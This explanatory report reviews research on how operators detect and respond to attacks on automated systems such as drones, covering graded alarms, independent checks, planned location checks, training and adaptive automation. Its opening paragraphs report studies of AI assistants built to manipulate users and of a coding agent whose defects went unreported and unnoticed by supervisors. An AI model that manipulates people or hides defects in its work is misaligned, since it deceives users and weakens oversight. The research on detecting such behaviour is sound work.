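*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compares a neutral assistant with two built to manipulate the people they advised. Nobody asked participants directly whether they had noticed the manipulation, but some mentioned signs of it. In financial tasks, 13.2 and 28.9 per cent of people who used the two manipulative assistants did so, compared with none who used the neutral one. In emotional tasks, the figures were 8.1 and 9.7 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent. These figures probably underestimate how many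 people noticed, since some may not have mentioned it. The participants were also receiving advice, not supervising an agent that an attacker had taken over.

Supervisors can also miss an agent's unintentional errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote software, and its work was either correct, visibly broken or defective in a way the agent did not report. People who missed the unreported defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it. A check that both correct and defective software would pass can make a supervisor more confident without showing whether the software is defective.

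## What reduces the load and improves reliance

Designers can help the operator of drone four at several steps between the first cue and the decision. A better warning makes the cue clearer, an independent source of position makes diagnosis easier, and a prepared response shortens the decision about what to do next. Training may help at every step, and automation can take over other tasks while the operator investigates. Each measure has a drawback, usually that it takes the operator's time or adds dependence on equipment that can also fail.

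### Warnings that carry more information

A bare alarm shows only that something may be wrong. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, also shows how likely the problem is, often by its colour. A specific warning identifies the affected component and may include a suggested response.

| Warning | Example for drone four | What the operator still has to work out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Possible attack | Whether it is real, what it affects and what to do | After many false alarms, the operator ignores it |
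| Graded | Attack probable | What it affects and what to do | The operator ignores the lower grades, some of which are real |
| Specific | GPS disagrees with inertial navigation; switch to inertial | Whether the diagnosis and the response are right | A wrong diagnosis sends the operator to the wrong component |

None of the experiments described here compared all three, but *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared a bare alarm with two graded ones. Forty-four students ran a simulated chemical plant, calculating orders and deciding whether to repair containers that an automatic check had flagged. They had five seconds for each decision and no other information about the container. They lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault.

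All three alarm systems were equally good at detecting faults. Each flagged 68 of 100 containers, about 29 of which were faulty. With the bare alarm, every flag was red and 43 per cent were correct. The three-stage system divided the same flags into red ones, which were correct 88 per cent of the time, and yellow ones, which were correct 29 per cent of the time. The four-stage system added amber flags, which were correct half the time, and the remaining yellow flags were correct 18 per cent of the time.

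| | Bare alarm | Three-stage | Four-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to red flags | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Responses to amber flags | – | – | 12 of 18 |
| Responses to yellow flags | – | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Needless repairs (estimate) | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Flagged faults left unrepaired (estimate) | 13 | 12 | 9 |

The estimates in the last two rows come from the response counts, because the students could not tell a correct flag from a false one of the same colour. With the bare alarm, for example, 57 per cent of the 38 repairs, or about 22, would have been needless.

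The students made fewer wrong decisions with each added stage. Wiczorek and colleagues found that the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Misses did not differ significantly, but with only about 15 people per group, a modest reduction could easily have gone undetected. The graded alarms did not improve the students' work on the orders. They had improved it in an earlier experiment with the same simulation, perhaps because students in that study answered more of the bare alarms and so had more time to save.

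The scoring matters here. Students with the bare alarm would have made about 29 wrong decisions if they had ignored every flag, compared with the 35 or so they actually made. If a miss costs more than a false alarm, responding is worthwhile when:

Chance that the warning is correct > cost of a needless response ÷ (cost of a needless response + cost of a miss)

If losing a drone is 20 times as bad as a needless return, the threshold for responding is 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so even a yellow flag with an 18 per cent chance of being correct would deserve a response. The colours could still help the operator decide which drone to deal with first, but one who treated yellow as green, as the students did, would lose drones.

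Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had reduced the four stages to two, in which case a bare alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (2020). The four-stage alarm and the stricter bare alarm both helped people tell real faults from false alarms better than the original bare alarm did. People missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, even though the alarm itself misses more.

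The 2014 experiment shows how this can happen. An alarm that sounded only for the amber and red cases would flag 34 containers, about 23 of them faulty. People who obeyed it every time would repair all 23. With the original alarm, the students repaired only about 16 of 29 faulty containers, because they ignored so many flags.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment with student pilots, found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one. Its results also favoured a more sensitive alert, with four false alarms for every miss, whereas Zirk and colleagues found advantages in a stricter one. The student pilots were monitoring the traffic themselves, so they may have been able to dismiss false alerts with little effort. The best threshold probably depends on how easily the operator can check an alert.

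More explanation can also raise trust without improving reliance. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues had 45 students monitor a simulated ground robot. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw the hazards and advantages that explained its actions, and a third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. On one questionnaire, trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the second group and fell slightly in the other two. On another, average trust moved in the same directions, but the changes did not differ significantly between the groups. Workload did not differ significantly either. The students only watched and answered questions, and the experiment did not test whether they would reject a wrong explanation.

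### Checks that do not share the fault

A second source of information helps with diagnosis only if the same fault or attacker cannot alter it. The camera on drone four is a better check on its GPS than a second GPS receiver would be, but attackers can target cameras too. AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions* reports that in test flights in Georgia in 2014, researchers corrupted the data on where a drone's camera was pointing, so people on the ground could not interpret the video.

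*Security Engineering Project* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2015) describes several ways to make a check more independent. Designers can use components from different manufacturers, compare digital data with a physical measurement, or calculate what one reading should be from several others. If only two components are compared, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which component is at fault. Adding a third allows the two that agree to outvote the other, as long as the same cause has not affected both.

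Horowitz and colleagues suggest combining GPS, Galileo and GLONASS receivers, claiming that the differences between the signals ensure that nobody could falsify all three at once. The differences do make a joint attack harder, but they don't make it impossible. Three receivers also add cost and weight, which matter on a small drone.

If a person makes the check, it takes their attention. Information that lets people validate an alarm can counter the cry-wolf effect, as Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey note in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. They combined it with graded alarms and examined how the results depended on how much effort cross-checking took. For the drone operator, a camera image beside the map would be easier to use than one that takes several clicks to open.

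### When to ask for a location check

A camera check is of little use over open water, where the operator has nothing to compare with the map, or after the drone has entered a hazard area. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that plans the drone's route together with the times to ask for a check. It aims to help diagnosis by requesting checks where the operator is likely to judge the drone's position correctly, and to keep workload down by limiting the number of requests.

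The method uses a map divided into a grid, the drone's starting point and target, and the hazard areas. It assumes that an attacker knows the drone's true position but can push it only slightly off course at each step, because detection software would catch a larger change.

It also needs an estimate of how likely an operator is to judge the position correctly at each location. Elfar and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of 100 pairs of locations, then trained a program to predict the ratings from terrain, roads and landmarks. If the locations on the map and in the camera view look very different, the program predicts that an operator will probably notice a false position.

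The planning is a game between the drone and the attacker:

1. The drone commits to several moves, followed by a location check.
2. The calculation then works through the attacker's possible responses. This order prevents the plan from relying on knowledge of the attack that the drone would not have.
3. If the check succeeds, the drone corrects its position and planning starts again from there. If it fails, the drone can move on or ask for another check.

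For each leg, the method maximises the probability that the drone avoids every hazard until it reaches an acceptable checkpoint and the operator completes a correct check there, all within a set number of moves. It then calculates how low any attacker could push the probability of reaching the final target, given a maximum number of checks.

Elfar and colleagues tried the method on a map of 10 by 10 squares. The guaranteed chance of a correct check fell the longer the drone flew without one. Checking after six moves was a good compromise because it added relatively little distance and was nearly as likely to succeed as checking after seven or eight. The method could guarantee a chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack only when the drone made more than four checks. That standard is very cautious, although the calculation also assumed no attack during the first leg.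 Building the model for an eight-move leg took about 92 minutes on a desktop processor, so this version could not replan during a busy flight.

The method ignores the skill and current workload of the operator making the check, so a request counts the same whether the operator is watching one drone or six. A cap on requests therefore limits task load, but workload could still be too high.

It also assumes that a repeated check is as likely to succeed as the first. If each check has an 80 per cent chance of being correct and the results are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of two checks is correct. But an operator who has just confused two similar road junctions may confuse them again. Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that operators who do not trust the advice may not follow it, and suggest explaining the plan to them.

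In a small evaluation, people judged which of two pictures was less likely to be mistaken for the target. One picture came from places an attacker could force the drone to reach on the shortest route, and the other from places reachable on the planned route. One group tended to favour the planned route, while the other, which had less time, showed no clear preference. The results give some support to the planned route, but no participant supervised drones with the planned checks, so the evaluation did not measure attack detection or workload.

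### Prepared responses for drone pilots

A prepared response helps once the operator accepts that something is wrong. Researchers from the University of Virginia and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, tested this in tabletop simulations with serving military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. A version of the Sentinel, the attack detector that Gay and colleagues later tested with ground-vehicle operators, detected attacks and proposed ways to reconfigure the aircraft, such as resetting a waypoint or switching from GPS to inertial navigation. Inertial navigation tracks the aircraft's own motion and is less accurate than GPS but harder for an attacker to falsify.

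The pilots found the attack detection useful, but AFCEA reports three reactions that the researchers had not expected:

- One pilot would still have ended the mission, because other parts of the attack might not have appeared yet.
- Another thought that immediate access to a cybersecurity expert would make it much less worrying to decide with too little knowledge.
- A third worried that an attacker could target the Sentinel itself and lead the pilot into a bad decision.

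All three concerns were reasonable. Resetting a waypoint repairs one symptom and is weak evidence that the attacker has gone. An expert could take over part of the diagnosis, but only if one is available and the radio link is safe to use. The third worry applies to any detection aid. Barry Horowitz, who wrote the article and helped develop the Sentinel, treats this risk as central to its design. The prototype ran three versions of its software on computers from three manufacturers, compared their outputs, and switched control between them at random every few seconds. Its monitoring functions needed only 300 to 500 lines of code, which makes them easier to inspect than the drone's own software.

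The article gives no error rates, response times or workload scores from Creech, and no count of the other pilots who shared these concerns. The exercises therefore show objections a designer should expect, but not whether the proposed responses improved decisions.

*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a fuller experiment that the Virginia researchers planned. The Sentinel alert would name the damaged subsystem and offer options such as reloading the original flight plan, landing the drone or calling in another. For some options, the display would predict how much of the system would work afterwards and how long recovery would take, with a margin of error for each. The pilot could also test the repair before continuing, which would address the first pilot's concern but take more time.

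The plan had 12 scenarios, with three hits, three misses, three false alarms and three correct rejections. This balance helps researchers separate the effects of different factors, but it would make the alerts useless as evidence of an attack. An attack would be present in half the scenarios with an alert and half of those without one, so a pilot who noticed this would be right to ignore the Sentinel. The results would be a poor guide to how people rely on a detector that usually works.

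The Virginia researchers did this work through the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), whose 2020 summary, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, describes the resulting simulation. Pilots chose recovery options and recorded their reasons and confidence. The researchers hypothesized that a pilot with the Sentinel would choose better than either would alone, but the summary gives no measured results.

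### Training for attacks

Practice could help operators consider an attack as a possible cause of a problem, test that explanation and choose a response. According to SERC, conventional military training is poorly suited to attacks because it aims for proficiency in well-defined procedures, while attacks vary widely and have no single solution. Kim and colleagues state that operators without special preparation do not respond promptly to a detected attack or choose recovery options reliably.

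SERC expects simulation to teach pilots to stay suitably suspicious when there is no alert and to question recommendations that do not fit the mission. Embry-Riddle's *Pilot Response to Cybersecurity Events* describes a university project that uses a motion simulator to study crews and aims to build a training module for pilots. Neither source reports a measured gain from training. The Creech pilots' approval of the attack detection doesn't show a gain either, because people can like a tool or a course without making better decisions.

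Pilots and the industry also disagree about how much to ask of crews. *Preparing Cyber-Ready Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers* reports that pilots want to be aware of cyber incidents and in control of them, while the industry believes that security tasks add to the workload of pilots and controllers. Both could be right, because training might make a diagnosis quicker but might also lead crews to investigate faults that they would otherwise have handled with a checklist.

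A fair test would randomly assign operators to attack training or to the same amount of practice with ordinary faults. Weeks later, both groups would face an unfamiliar attack, an ordinary fault and a false warning, and the researchers would count missed attacks and false alarms. Operators in the drone experiment recognised 78 per cent of real attacks and mistook 16 per cent of false warnings for attacks. If training raised these figures to 90 and 31 per cent, d′, which measures how well operators distinguish real attacks from false warnings, would still be about 1.8. They would catch more attacks only because they were readier to call anything an attack. That might be worthwhile with expensive drones, but a manager could get the same result by telling operators to be more cautious.

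Training did not prevent automation bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, so its benefits may be limited. But practice may reduce the tendency to stare at one display, as it did for drivers in Louw's study.

### Taking back control

Operators who override the automation have to do its job themselves, often at short notice. Researchers usually find that more automation lowers workload and improves routine performance, but leaves people less aware of the situation and slower or less accurate when they take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control.

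The students had to keep aircraft from coming too close together. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided whether to act. For the others, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. Each version failed on six of 30 conflicts, and the students had to notice and resolve those six themselves.

Students with less automation, and so more involvement, resolved the missed conflicts about 12 seconds faster, but they also intervened more often when no conflict existed. They did not resolve a significantly larger share of the missed conflicts, and their workload was slightly but not significantly higher (p = 0.08).

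Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues used the two ratings before each failure to predict what would happen. The table shows the results for both groups combined when a student's rating was one point above that student's average.

| One point above the student's own average | Odds of resolving a missed conflict |
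|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times lower |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times lower |
| Trust | 1.36 times higher |

For example, a student who normally resolves 80 per cent of missed conflicts would resolve about 70 per cent with one extra point of workload. Engagement did not predict performance in the combined data.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust could mean a student had learned to predict what the automation would do. This could explain the trust result, which may seem odd because people who trust automation more might be expected to watch it less. Ratings and performance might also both have varied with the traffic, so none of these results proves that changing a student's state would change performance.

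The predictions also differed between studies. In 2022, members of the same team found that rising trust slowed people using the more automated version, and that workload had no effect. When they repeated that condition in 2025, trust had no significant effect and higher workload reduced the share of conflicts resolved. The participants were students, and the automation failed only by missing conflicts. An operator who suspects an attack may also have to take over while the screen shows false information.

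### Shifting tasks to the automation

Adaptive automation changes how work is divided between the operator and the system as conditions change. A system might estimate the operator's workload, take over a task when the estimate exceeds a limit, and return the task when the estimate falls. Conklin and colleagues propose such a system for submarine crews, with workload estimated from the vessel's situation.

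Griffiths and colleagues see problems with each way of estimating an operator's workload. Performance falls only once the operator is already struggling. Physiological measures can give earlier warning but may not reliably reflect a person's mental state. Asking operators for ratings may be impractical while they work. High workload can also be a reason to give the automation either more or less to do, because it means the operator needs help, but students with high workload were also worse at catching the automation's failures.

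Diagnosing a suspected attack raises the operator's workload, so a system that responded only to workload would take over more tasks just when the operator had reason to doubt it. Automation that shares no software or data with the suspect component could still help. If the automation does share either, handing over tasks may do more harm than leaving the operator overloaded.

The risk can be compared with the time saved. In the earlier invented example, one drone's false position raised the chance of a false position on each of the other five from 1 to about 19 per cent. Suppose that letting the automation steer those five for a minute frees time worth 60, that a drone with a false position would be lost unless the operator was checking it, and that each loss counts as 100.

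Expected loss on an ordinary day: 5 × 0.01 × 100 = 5

Expected loss during the suspected attack: 5 × 0.188 × 100 = 94

The handover is well worth it on an ordinary day, but not during the suspected attack. Handing over the task of counting road junctions would be safer, because a wrong count does far less harm than losing a drone.

The system also has to decide whether to ask before taking over a task. Lin and colleagues found that overloaded operators tended to use automation less, so an offer of help may go unanswered. Taking over without asking avoids that problem, but the operator could then lose track of who is steering which drone. Griffiths and colleagues mention rescheduling tasks as another form of adaptation. The system could postpone the junction counts until the operator has dealt with drone four, which would free some time without giving the automation any more control.
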